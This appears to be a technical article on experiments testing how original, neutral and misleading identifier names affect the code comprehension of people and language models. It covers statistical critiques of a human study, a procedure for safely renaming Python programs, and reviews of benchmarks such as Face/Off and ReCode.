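Each value is the sum of the three before it, so the series runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13. The question asked for `myFunct(14)`, which is 927. A student who sees the pattern can calculate this on paper with a dozen short sums. Yet only one of the 12 answers to the versions with original and misleading names was correct. Most of the wrong answers were close to the input, such as 12 and 15, or small, such as 3 and 5.

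Lack of experience may also have contributed to the low scores. Of the 50 students, 16 had never used JavaScript, 14 had never used Python and five had used neither. As in Beniamini and colleagues' bit-counting task, most answers were wrong anyway, so names could make little difference. A small drop in this group's scores after renaming is therefore weak evidence that people in general can ignore misleading names.

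Nguyen and colleagues also found that correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones when names were original or neutral, as one would expect if students who understood the code worked quickly. When names were misleading, correct answers tended to be slower. The researchers suggest that some students trusted the names and gave quick, wrong answers, while others slowed down and followed the logic. This is plausible, but there were only 46 correct answers with misleading names, spread over 20 functions of varying difficulty.

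### The names in this experiment

The researchers replaced every function's name with a placeholder such as `myFunct`, except in the misleading version. The function above was originally called `fibfib`, a strong hint that it resembles the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Students never saw that name, even in the version with "original" names. The 1.8-point drop for neutral names therefore measures only the effect of removing variable names after the function's name, often the most informative one, had already been removed.

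Masking the function name is reasonable in a study of variable names, and Avidan and Feitelson did it too. But here the misleading version changes both the variable names and the function name. In the example, the variable `n` became `_lastNSecs`, and the placeholder `myFunct` became `smoothArea`. If students do worse, the experiment can't show which change caused it. A cleaner design would use `fibfib` in the original version, a placeholder in the neutral one and a false name in the misleading one.

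The misleading names were also unlikely to produce a recognisable mistake. Nguyen and colleagues collected names from CodeSearchNet, a large set of functions from real projects, and sorted them by subject. For each function, they drew names at random from a single subject, so the names went together but didn't describe anything the function might plausibly have done.

A reader can predict an answer from the name `largest_odd`, but not from `smoothArea` when the input is 14, so nothing links a student's wrong answer of 12 or 15 to the name. Names that fit the code this badly may also make readers more careful. Nguyen and colleagues give this explanation for why students did slightly better with misleading names than with neutral ones in JavaScript. The experiment shows how people cope with irrelevant names, but provides little evidence of how well they resist a believable false one.

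### How precise the human figures are

Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with misleading names than with original ones. To see how much of that could be chance, let *p₁* = 53/131 and *p₂* = 46/121 be the two accuracies. If every answer is independent, the standard error of the difference is

*SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/131 + p₂(1 − p₂)/121] ≈ 0.062*

or 6.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a loss of 14.5 points to a gain of 9.6. The results are therefore compatible with misleading names doing serious harm, doing nothing, or helping a good deal. Even the largest drop, 9.4 points for code that was both flattened and renamed, has an interval that includes zero (from 21.2 points lost to 2.5 gained).

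The answers are not independent, because each student gave 12 and each function received about 30. Ignoring this could make the interval too wide or too narrow. Most students saw several versions, so an analysis that allowed for each student's ability could remove some noise. But if renaming hurts on some functions and helps on others, 20 functions are too few to give a reliable average for code in general.

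The results for the two languages suggest this concern is real. With misleading names, accuracy fell by 17 points in JavaScript and rose by 12.5 in Python, and the small overall drop is the average of the two. In JavaScript, all four altered versions did worse than the original by more than chance would readily explain, if we again treat the answers as independent. But all four comparisons use the same 67 answers as their baseline, so if those answers were unusually good, every drop would look larger. None of the gains in Python is clear enough to rule out chance.

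Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged students to make assumptions. For one function that returned a list of words, students who saw the original names often gave the right text, "Hi my name is John", but didn't write it as a list. Students who saw neutral names were more likely to get the format right. That may explain the result for this function, but the study used only ten functions per language, so the difference between the Python and JavaScript results may have more to do with those particular functions than with the languages.

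The mix of languages also affects the ranking of the versions. Python questions were easier (46% correct, against 27% in JavaScript), and they made up a larger share of the answers with neutral names than of those with original names. If both languages count equally, accuracy is 40.4% with original names, 36.9% with neutral names and 38.1% with misleading ones. The drop from original to neutral names roughly doubles, and misleading names no longer look worse than neutral ones.

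A useful human baseline would need far more answers. Suppose that accuracy really falls from 40% to 35%, and that an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent answers needed for each version is approximately

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.40 − 0.35)² ≈ 1,470*

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Nguyen and colleagues had between 106 and 131 answers per version, which gives the same chance of detecting only a much larger fall, of about 16 points. At 12 questions each, an experimenter would need about 245 students to compare two versions and more than 600 to compare all five.

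A general estimate of what people lose to misleading names would require many more functions as well as more students. With 1,470 answers per version but still only 20 functions, the experimenter would have about 73 answers to each version of each function. That would be a good baseline for a model tested on those same functions.

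## Building renamed versions of a program

Testing a model on hundreds of functions requires a script to rename the identifiers, and a bug in the script can look like a weakness in the model. For example, if the script gives two variables the same name, the renamed program may return something different from the original. An experimenter who grades answers against the original's output would then mark a model wrong for tracing the renamed program correctly.

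### The procedure

Find-and-replace is too crude. In `total_even`, replacing `number` with `var2` also turns `numbers` into `var2s`, and replacing `total` with `var1` turns the function's name into `var1_even`. A script should work instead on the program's *syntax tree*, in which every assignment, loop and name is a separate node. In outline:

```text
rename(program, test_inputs):
    tree    = parse(program)
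    groups  = sets of occurrences that refer to the same thing
    safe    = groups whose names may change
    kept    = all other names in the program
    mapping = a different new name for each safe group
    choose again if a new name is a Python keyword or is in kept
    renamed = tree with all safe names replaced at once
    require   renamed compiles
    require   pattern(renamed) == pattern(tree)
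    require   renamed(x) == program(x) for every x in test_inputs
    return renamed
```

Python comes with tools for the first two steps. Its `ast` module builds the tree. Its `symtable` module, as the Python documentation's *symtable* page explains, reports the scope of every identifier, including whether it is a parameter, a local variable or an import. For `total_even`, the script should find four groups:

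| Name | Kind | Lines where it occurs | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total_even` | Function | 1 | `func1` |
| `numbers` | Parameter | 1, 3 | `var0` |
| `total` | Local variable | 2, 5 (twice), 6 | `var1` |
| `number` | Local variable | 3, 4, 5 | `var2` |

A renaming script can easily miss some occurrences of a name. According to the Python documentation's *ast* page, the tree stores the names of functions and parameters as plain strings, whereas a variable in the body has a `Name` node. A script that changed only `Name` nodes would leave `numbers` in the first line but change it to `var0` in the loop, so the function would crash.

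The script also has to make all the replacements at once. Suppose it is meant to swap `total` and `number`. If it first changes every `total` to `number`, and then every `number` to `total`, both variables end up named `total`.

The `pattern` check catches this kind of mistake. It works out the groups again from the finished program and gives each one a letter, in order of appearance. Both `total_even` and its neutral version should reduce to this:

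```text
def A(B):
    C = 0
    for D in B:
        if D % 2 == 0:
            C = C + D
    return C
```

Two programs are *alpha-equivalent* if they differ only in their choice of names. Shen and colleagues checked for alpha-equivalence in one experiment, and also confirmed that each version parsed and compiled. Compiling is a separate test because Python's parser doesn't check scopes. For example, the parser accepts a function with two parameters called `var0`, but the compiler rejects it.

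Running the program on a few inputs can't replace the pattern check. Here is `total_even` after a faulty script has given `total` and `number` the same name:

```python
def func1(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var1 in var0:
        if var1 % 2 == 0:
            var1 = var1 + var1
    return var1
```

Given [2, 4, 6], this version returns 12, as the original does, because it doubles the last number and 6 + 6 happens to equal 2 + 4 + 6. Given [3, 4, 6, 9], it returns 9 instead of 10. The pattern check finds the fault without any inputs, because this version uses three letters instead of four.

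Experimenters still need to run both versions, because a program can use its own names in ways that the pattern doesn't show. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, ran every altered program to confirm that it matched the original. They also left out tasks that involved randomness or anything outside the program, because such programs can behave differently from one run to the next even when the names don't change.

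Layout can differ between versions too. Python's `ast.unparse` turns a syntax tree back into code, but it drops comments and may change the formatting. If only the renamed version goes through this step, the two versions may differ in layout and comments as well as names. The experimenter can avoid this by putting the original through the same step, or by using LibCST, a library that keeps the formatting.

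### When renaming changes behaviour

Existing renaming tools make mistakes. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested Rope, a tool that restructures Python programs, by making 1,152 changes of various kinds, including renamings, to a text-processing library of more than 3,000 lines. They found 29 bugs, some of which also occurred in the programming environments PyCharm and PyDev.

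Rope allowed Python keywords as new names, which caused errors in 316 of 317 attempts. Reusing existing names caused errors less often. Renaming a method to match one of the library's fields (variables that belong to an object) introduced type errors in 39 of 150 attempts. Rope's developers replied to one bug report that avoiding such clashes was the user's responsibility. Experimenters who take new names from the program itself or from another program therefore need to check for clashes themselves.

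The most troublesome cases are those where the program still runs but gives a different answer. One involves *keyword arguments*, which match values to parameters by name:

```python
def difference(first, second):
    return first - second

difference(first=5, second=2)    # 3
```

Python reports an error if a script renames `first` to `var0` in the function but not in the call. If the script instead swaps `first` and `second` only in the function, the program runs and returns −3.

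A program can also look up a name from a piece of text. The expression `getattr(box, "width", 0)` returns the `width` attribute of `box`, or 0 if there isn't one. If a script renames the attribute but not the text `"width"`, the expression returns 0 without raising an error. Renaming can similarly break code that uses `eval` or `locals`.

Another danger is *name capture*, in which a new name takes over a reference that belonged to something else:

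```python
def scale(values, factor):
    return [factor * v for v in values]
```

Given [1, 2, 3] and 2, the function returns [2, 4, 6]. Renaming `v` to `factor` makes the second line multiply each number by itself, so the function returns [1, 4, 9].

Some code prints the names of its variables. In Python, the expression `f"{x=}"` is short for `f"x={x}"`, as alexwlchan explains in *Python's f-strings support = for self-documenting expressions*. If `total` is 10, `f"{total=}"` gives `total=10`. Renaming `total` to `var1` in the program's text changes the output to `var1=10`. Renaming it in the syntax tree leaves the output unchanged, because the tree stores `total=` as fixed text, but the old name remains visible.

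Other names are defined by Python or a library. A program that imports `sqrt` from the `math` library can't import `var0` instead, because the library contains nothing with that name. Python also relies on certain method names. In an example from Oliveira and colleagues, Rope renamed a method from `__lt__` to `compare`, and the program could no longer compare two objects with `<`, because Python calls `__lt__` to evaluate `<`.

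Shen and colleagues did not change external names in their main experiments. In another experiment, they added lines that gave external functions and variables new local names. This keeps the behaviour but makes the program longer, so they also tested programs with similar extra lines and no renaming. The extra lines alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 78% to 64% at judging whether a description matched the code. For most tests, it is simpler to leave imported and built-in names unchanged in every version, and to drop any program that uses its own names as data. The experimenter should report how many programs this removes, since the remaining ones may be simpler than average.

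### Clues outside the variable names

A function's name is often the strongest clue to what it does. Shen and colleagues found that replacing it harmed models' summaries more than replacing a parameter or a local variable, even though the function name appeared only about once per program. The script should therefore replace the function name along with the others, including where the function calls itself. The question in the prompt should also use the new name, because asking what `total_even([3, 4, 6, 9])` returns would reveal the original.

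Someone who wants to know which names matter can make two extra versions, one with only the function's name changed and one with only the variable names changed. The original version should keep the function's name, which Nguyen and colleagues masked.

Comments and *docstrings* (descriptions placed at the start of a function) can also reveal the answer. The docstring "Return the sum of the even numbers" makes the name `total_even` redundant. Standard renaming commands may not update this text; the system in *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026), for example, updates comments with a separate find-and-replace tool. For output prediction, the best solution is to remove comments and docstrings from every version, including the original.

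Some tasks, such as matching descriptions to code, need a description of each function in words. Shen and colleagues replaced the function's name wherever it appeared in its description, but left the rest of the text unchanged. Only 2 of their 600 descriptions contained the name, so this made little difference to their averages.

Error messages and other text inside the program are harder to deal with. A message such as "total must be positive" contains an old variable name, but changing it would change the program's behaviour. A useful final check is to split the original names into words, search each renamed version for them, and inspect the matches. Some will be harmless, but a program whose purpose is still clear from them is a poor test of how a model performs without names.

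### How much names vary between programmers

An experiment also needs a mild condition, in which the names are different but about as good. Such names are easy to justify because programmers rarely agree on a name. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues described programming situations to 234 students and professionals and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions involved (*How Developers Choose Names*). Some participants read the descriptions in Hebrew so that they couldn't copy English words into their names.

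To estimate how often two developers would choose the same name, the researchers added up the squares of the names' shares:

*P = Σ pᵢ²*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of people who chose name *i*. If half choose `total` and half choose `sum`, then *P* = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Across 47 sets of answers, *P* ranged from 2.5% to 64.6%, with a median of only 6.9%. The highest was for a data structure representing a maze, which 28 of 35 people gave the same name.

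The low figures overstate how often people agree, because the formula also compares each answer with itself. In one case, 41 people gave 40 different names, and the formula gives 2.6%, but only one of the 820 possible pairs of people chose the same name, which is about 0.1%.

Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, used a method closer to a renaming test and confirmed that agreement on names is low. They gave people code with single-letter variable names and asked for better ones. One of their experiments used real functions, each renamed `foo`, and included parameters and local variables. The original experiment had covered only the main variables of imaginary programs.

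The name in a real program is one of many that a competent programmer might have chosen. If a model can reason about code, it should be about as accurate when `total` is renamed `running_sum`. If its accuracy falls, the model may depend on particular words, or the original names may have helped it recall a program from its training data. Lost information is an unlikely explanation, because the two names convey similar information.

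Alternative names need checking because a reasonable name can still be ambiguous. Feitelson and colleagues asked what `add([1,2,3], [4,5,6])` would return. About 71% answered [5, 7, 9], which adds the lists item by item, and 21% answered [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], which joins them. If the function joins the lists, the name `add` would mislead most readers.

The most convincing alternative names come from programmers who see the code with its names masked, as in Alpern's experiments. An easier method is to change a name's words but keep its meaning. *Towards a Model to Appraise and Suggest Identifier Names* (2021) counts synonyms (`pictureLock` to `photoLock`), reordered words and changes between singular and plural as preserving meaning. By contrast, changing `button` to `customMediaRouteButton` adds information, which makes the name more specific.

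### The naming conditions

The table shows eight ways to change the names in `total_even`. The examples replace `total_even`, `numbers`, `total` and `number`, in that order.

| Condition | Example | Closest human experiment | What it isolates | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alternative | `sum_evens`, `values`, `running_sum`, `value` | None directly; Feitelson and colleagues collected names of this kind | Dependence on the original wording | Length, and how precise the names are |
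| Abbreviation | `tot_ev`, `nums`, `tot`, `num` | Lawrie, Hofmeister, Scanniello and their colleagues | Shortening a word that readers can still recognise | Unusual tokens; some short forms suggest another word |
| Single letter | `a`, `b`, `c`, `d` | Hofmeister and colleagues; Avidan and Feitelson | Loss of words | Much shorter names; letters such as `i` have their own meanings |
| Neutral | `func1`, `var0`, `var1`, `var2` | Ceccato and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Loss of meaning | Names look alike, and often have more tokens |
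| Confusable | `l1l1`, `l11l`, `ll11`, `l1ll` | None directly; the placeholders of Nguyen and colleagues come closest | Difficulty telling names apart, when compared with neutral names | Many tokens in rare combinations |
| Other-domain | `treat_patient`, `glands`, `insulin`, `enzyme` | Nguyen and colleagues | Irrelevant meaning | Longer and rarer words |
| Misleading | `largest_odd`, `values`, `largest`, `value` | Avidan and Feitelson's accidental cases, such as `replaceChars` | A believable false meaning | Length; some false names fit better than others |
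| Shuffled | `total_even`, `total`, `number`, `numbers` | None | Whether each name belongs to the right thing | The topic stays recognisable; token count changes slightly |

Every renaming condition changes something besides the meaning of the names, such as their length. Le and colleagues' *When Names Disappear* used two collections of programs with very different names. The median variable name had about 8 characters in ClassEval, which resembles ordinary software, and about 2 in LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming contests. A placeholder such as `var10` shortens a typical name in ClassEval and lengthens one in LiveCodeBench. Experimenters should record the length of each version in characters and in the tested model's own tokens, and check whether performance drops more where the length changed most.

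If accuracy falls when `total` is renamed to a confusable name like `l11l`, the cause could be lost meaning or mixed-up names. A further fall from `var1` to `l11l` is better evidence of a mix-up because neither name describes the variable, though unusual tokens might also contribute. Single letters are easier to tell apart, and Alpern and colleagues skipped `i` and `j`, the usual loop counters.

Misleading names need the most preparation. Shen and colleagues took them from a randomly chosen donor program and matched them by kind and order of appearance, so that a function took a function's name, for instance. The names for `total_even` could come from this donor:

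```python
def largest_odd(values):
    largest = 0
    for value in values:
        if value % 2 == 1 and value > largest:
            largest = value
    return largest
```

This program is a good donor of names because it accepts the same kind of input as the original and gives a specific wrong answer, 9, for [3, 4, 6, 9]. A randomly chosen donor may take a different kind of input, or may be so similar to the original that its names are hardly misleading. It is better to choose at random only from programs that accept the original's input and return a different answer.

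Le, Nguyen and Nguyen measured how far new names are from old ones in meaning. They used a model that represents each name as a list of numbers, and calculated the average distance *D* between paired names. The extra distance due to misleading names is

*Δ = D(original, misleading) − D(original, neutral)*

This score is useful for describing a set of names, but it can't be used to judge how strongly they mislead. The researchers compared the names outside their programs, so the score doesn't measure whether a false name is believable in context. A distant name like `smoothArea` may mislead less than a close one like `largest_odd`.

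### ReCode's renaming operators

Many of these methods have precedents in *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), an early test of how small changes to a prompt affect models that write code. It included more than 30 kinds of change to names, descriptions, syntax or layout. The changes to function names were mostly small. For example, `find_char_long` could become `findCharLong`, `finf_char_long` (a typing error), `found_chars_long` (different word forms) or `discover_char_long` (a synonym).

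For variables, Wang and colleagues gave the model the first half of a solution and renamed only its most frequent variable. The new name was a suggestion from the language model CodeBERT, a placeholder such as `VAR_0`, or a random string of letters and digits. The first is roughly a natural alternative, and the other two are roughly neutral names. ReCode had no equivalent of a donor program, and a model could still read every other variable's name. ReCode also tested code writing, so a model could understand the half it was given and still fail.

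Synonyms from a general dictionary can be wrong for code. In one description, automatic substitution replaced "string" with "chain", a synonym in everyday English but not in programming. Shen and colleagues suspect that their own automatically chosen replacement names introduced unwanted associations, which could explain why those names sometimes hurt code completion more than placeholders did.

ReCode established the useful practice of making several random versions of each prompt. It counted a model as successful only if every version led to a correct solution. This rule is useful for testing whether a system ever fails, but it can exaggerate the effect of names. A model that has a 90% chance of answering each of five versions correctly, whatever the names, gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Compared with a single attempt at the original, that is a drop of 31 points that names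 did not cause. A fair comparison would require five correct answers to the original as well.

### Which versions to make, and how many

A basic test needs four versions of the program, with original, natural alternative, neutral and misleading names. Comparing results for the original and alternative names shows the effect of changing the words while keeping their meaning. Comparing alternative with neutral names shows the effect of removing that meaning, and comparing neutral with misleading names shows the effect of adding a false one. An experimenter needs the natural alternatives to tell whether a model relies on informative names or just the ones it has seen before, and the neutral names to separate the effect of missing meaning from that of false meaning.

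Some questions call for other conditions. Other-domain names help show whether errors come from a name's false meaning or whether any out-of-place word would cause them. Confusable names suit a study of how models keep track of variables. Shuffled names keep the program's vocabulary, so they can show whether a model attaches each word to the right variable or just picks up the general topic. Abbreviations and single letters are mainly useful for comparing results with the human experiments that used them.

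Each changed condition should have several random renamings of every program. One donor may supply an especially convincing false name, while another supplies one that happens to fit. Suppose an experimenter makes *r* renamings of a program and collects *k* answers to each. The variance of the program's average score in that condition is approximately

*σ²(names) / r + σ²(answers) / (r × k)*

where *σ²(names)* is the variation between renamings and *σ²(answers)* is the variation between repeated answers to the same version. Five answers to one renaming leave the first term at its full size. One answer to each of five renamings costs the same and divides both terms by five.

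For 100 programs, five renamings in each of the three changed conditions make 1,500 versions. Collecting one answer for each version and five for each original takes 2,000 answers. The experimenter should average the scores within each program before averaging across programs, because the five renamings of `total_even` all test the same program. Keeping every version and its score also helps, since a large drop that comes from a single donor may be due to one unlucky name.

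## Testing whether wrong names steer the answer

After renaming the programs, the experimenter has to decide what to ask about them. The same renaming can cause a large drop in performance on one task and none on another, because only some questions depend on names. Tasks also differ in how easily the experimenter can tell whether the false names caused a wrong answer.

### What to ask about the code

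When a model summarises code, it needs names as evidence, since the arithmetic alone can't show whether a calculation is for a tax or a tip. Names are also evidence in code search, which means finding the function that best fits a description in words. A model that does worse on these tasks without names has lost information it needed.

In output prediction, the code's logic determines the answer. Le and colleagues give the example of a function that doubles a piece of text, then puts a "b" before it and an "a" after it. For "hi", it returns "bhihia". The model reached the right answer through the same steps with and without the original names.

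The table shows what different tasks would ask about `total_even`, and how a model might answer if it trusted names from `largest_odd`.

| Task | Question | Does the logic settle it? | Answer that follows the false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | What does this function do? | Yes, except for what the numbers stand for | "Finds the largest odd number" |
| Searching | Which function adds up even numbers? | Usually | Ranks this function low |
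| Matching | Does "adds up the even numbers" describe this? | Usually | "No" |
| Completing | What is the rest of the function? | Only if the first part determines the rest | Code that keeps the larger of two numbers |
| Inferring a type | Does `total` hold a number, text or a list? | Yes | "A number", which is also correct |
| Predicting output | What does it return for [3, 4, 6, 9]? | Yes | 9 |

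The type question shows that a false name can mislead only if it suggests a different answer. To use that task, an experimenter would need a name that suggests text or a list.

Summaries are also hard to score. Shen and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which compares a model's summary with a human-written one by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.8 out of 100 on intact code and 15.0 on the same code with neutral names. It also scored 15.0 when the researchers kept the original names but shuffled the code's tokens, which destroys the program. The matching scores show that ROUGE-L measures vocabulary more than understanding.

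### Counting the answers that follow the names

The difference in a model's accuracy between code with neutral names and code with misleading names estimates how much harm the misleading names do. But it doesn't show that the model believed those names, since out-of-place words might just have distracted it.

A more direct test counts how often the model gives the donor program's answer:

*S = P(donor's answer | misleading names) − P(donor's answer | neutral names)*

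The second term allows for ordinary mistakes that happen to match the donor's answer. It works best when the input makes such matches rare. Given [3, 4, 6, 9], a reader could answer 9 because it is the last number or the largest. Given [4, 3, 7, 12, 5, 6], `total_even` returns 22 and the donor returns 7, which is not the first, last or largest number, so a model that answers 7 has probably followed the name.

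Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 programs right with original names, 84 with neutral names and 70 with misleading ones. It gives the donor's answer twice with neutral names and 14 times with misleading ones. Removing the original names lowered accuracy by 6 points, and adding misleading ones lowered it by a further 14. *S* is 12 points, so most of that further loss consists of answers that match the misleading names. The estimate is probably too low, because a model can follow a misleading name and then make another mistake. In the example above, a model that answered 12 might have looked for the largest number and forgotten that it had to be odd.

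### Matching code to descriptions

In Face/Off, Shen and colleagues used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet for the matching, searching and summarising tasks. They used HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, for the completion task. Each program appeared in four versions, with its original names, similar names chosen by a language model, neutral names, or names from another program picked at random.

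The matching task gave the model a function and a description and required a yes-or-no answer on whether they matched. Half of the descriptions were correct and half came from unrelated functions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 88.3% with original names, 79.7% with neutral names and 67.9% with misleading ones. Accuracy understates the effect, because a model that always answers "no" gets 50%. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with original names, 59% with neutral names and 39% with misleading ones. It rejected nearly all of the incorrect descriptions with all three kinds of names.

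When a model rejects a correct description, the wrong names may have misled it, or it may just be less likely to answer "yes" when the code looks strange. The researchers therefore ran a second version, in which the model had to choose between the correct description and the donor's description, shown side by side. The table compares accuracy on the two versions.

| Model | Yes or no: original | Neutral | Misleading | Two choices: original | Neutral | Misleading |
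|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 67.6% | 57.2% | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

When choosing between two descriptions, three of the four models lost almost no accuracy with neutral names but 20 to 25 percentage points with misleading ones. These models could evidently choose the right description without the original names, so the misleading names must have caused the drop.

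The same three models had lost 5 to 9 points with neutral names in the yes-or-no version. Some of that loss probably came from a bias against answering "yes", and choosing between two descriptions removes that bias. The choice is also easier, because the donor's description usually concerns something quite different, so a rough idea of the topic is enough. Neutral naming left the names of outside functions in place, and these can reveal the topic, as when the code calls a function that opens a network connection. A score of 99% with neutral names is therefore not evidence that a model followed the logic closely.

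There is also a limit to what the errors show. With only two options, every mistake counts as a vote for the donor, including a blind guess. If the false names steer the model on a share *s* of the programs and leave it guessing on a share *g*, its error rate is

*e = s + g/2*

GPT-4o-mini's error rate with misleading names was 23.9%. It could have followed the names on about 24% of programs and never guessed, guessed on about 48% and never followed the names, or done some of each. GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate of 52.4% is just as ambiguous, because guessing alone would give about 50%. Only an accuracy well below 50% would rule out guessing as the sole explanation.

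As a fairly simple control, the experimenter could keep the same two descriptions but take the misleading names from a third program, unrelated to either description. If the errors persisted, strange names would be confusing the model. If the errors disappeared, the donor's names must have led the model to the donor's description.

GPT-3.5-turbo's yes-or-no score with neutral names in the table is doubtful. Shen and colleagues give it as 67.6% in their main results but 71.5% elsewhere, and 71.5% is also the model's main score with similar names. The drop for neutral names is therefore either 10.7 or 6.8 points. The other three models have no such discrepancy.

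### Open-ended answers

A summary or completion can be wrong in many ways, so a model is unlikely to match the donor's meaning by guessing. Shen and colleagues compared summaries of misleadingly named code with the donor's description and with a random unrelated one. The summaries were more similar to the donor's description than to the random one, but most similar to the correct description.

This is evidence that the names influenced the wording, but not necessarily that the model misunderstood the code. For example, "Adds each even value to `largest`" accurately describes the misleading version of `total_even`, yet it shares a word with the donor's description. Someone would have to read the summaries to know how many were false.

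In the completion task, each model received a function's first line and the beginning of its body, but no description of the problem, and had to write the rest. The researchers ran the result against hidden tests. Neutral names did little harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 86% to 89%. Misleading names lowered the four models' scores by 11 to 29 percentage points.

In one example, the original function computed the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean, and its first line calculated the mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function correctly with its original names and with neutral names. When the names came from a function called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

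The model clearly followed the name here, but that is harder to call a mistake. A line that calculates a mean doesn't determine what the function should do next, so the name is reasonable evidence of what the programmer wanted. A model might also complete the neutral version from memory, since HumanEval is widely used. A test of reasoning needs a partial program with only one sensible completion.

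Scores dropped most on code search. The researchers scored each search by the reciprocal of the correct function's rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 1/10. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average for OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 fell from 91 with original names to 72 with neutral names and 47 with misleading ones. A system like this turns the code and the query into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, without working through the program, so the result is much better evidence about the reliability of code search than about reasoning.

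### When nearby code gives the answer

Shen and colleagues also ran a control in which the target's name should have been unnecessary. They asked for the type of a variable whose type was clear from the surrounding code, as in this line:

```python
user_count = ", ".join(parts)
```

`join` always produces text, so `user_count` holds text even though its name suggests a number. The control used 317 variables from 217 projects, and the models chose from 15 types. The researchers gave each variable its original name, a neutral name or a real name associated with a different type.

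Replacing the original names changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with original names, 79.5% with neutral names and 84.9% with misleading ones. It did significantly better with misleading names than with neutral ones, the opposite of what one would expect if misleading names did harm.

The control does not show that models ignore false names when the code settles the question, because the researchers changed only one name in each program and left the rest informative, unlike in the main tasks. Most of the variables also held simple types, such as numbers or text, on which the models were already near their maximum score. To show that the evidence in the code made the difference, the experimenter would have to rename everything and ask harder questions, such as what the program will output.

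### Trying to remove the effect

Shen and colleagues tested whether the models relied on misleading names only because they hadn't been warned about them. In one prompt, they included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. In another, they warned the models that the names might have been altered and asked them to replace the names with neutral ones before summarising. Some scores with misleading names improved, but no prompt eliminated the gap between these scores and those with the original names.

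They also further trained three smaller models on code with original names, neutral names, or an equal mix of both. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores of the models' summaries.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on original names | Neutral | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original names | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| | Neutral names | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| | Mix | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| CodeT5 | Original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
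| | Neutral names | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| | Mix | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original names | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| | Neutral names | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| | Mix | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on neutral names helped most with misleading code and slightly worsened results when the names were good. A summary should benefit from good names, so the gap with original names shouldn't be eliminated. The gap between neutral and misleading names is a better measure of how much false names steer the model. Training on the mix widened that gap for all three models (for CodeT5, from 5.1 to 6.9 points). The models got better at describing code without informative names, but not much better at ignoring false names.

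A simpler precaution is to run a script that replaces all the names before the model sees the code. In the two-choice test, that would have brought three of the models back to about 99%. But as Shen and colleagues point out, it also discards accurate and useful names.

All of these results come from old models. Face/Off tested no reasoning models and no model released after July 2024. The experiments show that false names can steer a language model and how to detect it, but not how large the effect is in current models.

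### When losing names helps

Two other studies replaced names with uninformative ones, so they measure the effect of removing a clue rather than giving a false one. Their results were nearly opposite, largely because they addressed different questions.

In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked models whether Java methods implemented particular algorithms, such as bubble sort or binary search. The test set contained about 1,000 real implementations among more than 70,000 methods from open-source projects. The researchers then replaced the identifiers with random names and asked again.

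They measured *recall*, the share of real implementations that the model found, and *precision*, the share of the methods it picked that were real implementations.

| Model | Recall: original | Random names | Precision: original | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 88% | 60% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 84% | 67% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 90% | 85% | 59% | 76% |

In Neumüller and colleagues' table, recall fell by 4 to 5 points for two of the models and rose by 4 points for Llama, although they write that it fell for all three. Precision improved for every model, probably because some of the original names were misleading. A model might misidentify a method as a bubble sort because it is called `sort`, and hiding the name removes that cue.

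A model that becomes more cautious tends to find fewer implementations and make fewer false claims, even if it is no better at recognizing which code is an implementation. Caution could therefore explain some of the change in GPT-4o mini and Mixtral, but not the change in Llama, which found more implementations and made fewer false claims.

The way the test set was built may have exaggerated the benefit of removing names. Its creators used text patterns to find candidate methods, then had people check them. This search would tend to collect methods that contain the right words but do something else. Removing names might help less in ordinary code, where fewer of them are misleading.

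Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in accuracy in *The Code Barrier*. They tested 13 models on 250 Java solutions to programming problems, with the comments removed. Uninformative names lowered the share of accurate descriptions by 18.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 for some models, but by only 7.3 for GPT-4o. Adding code that did nothing lowered the share by 6.2 points on average, and encrypting the program's numbers and text lowered it by 21.4. Numbers and text may therefore be as useful to a model as names are, although the encryption also added complicated code for recovering the values.

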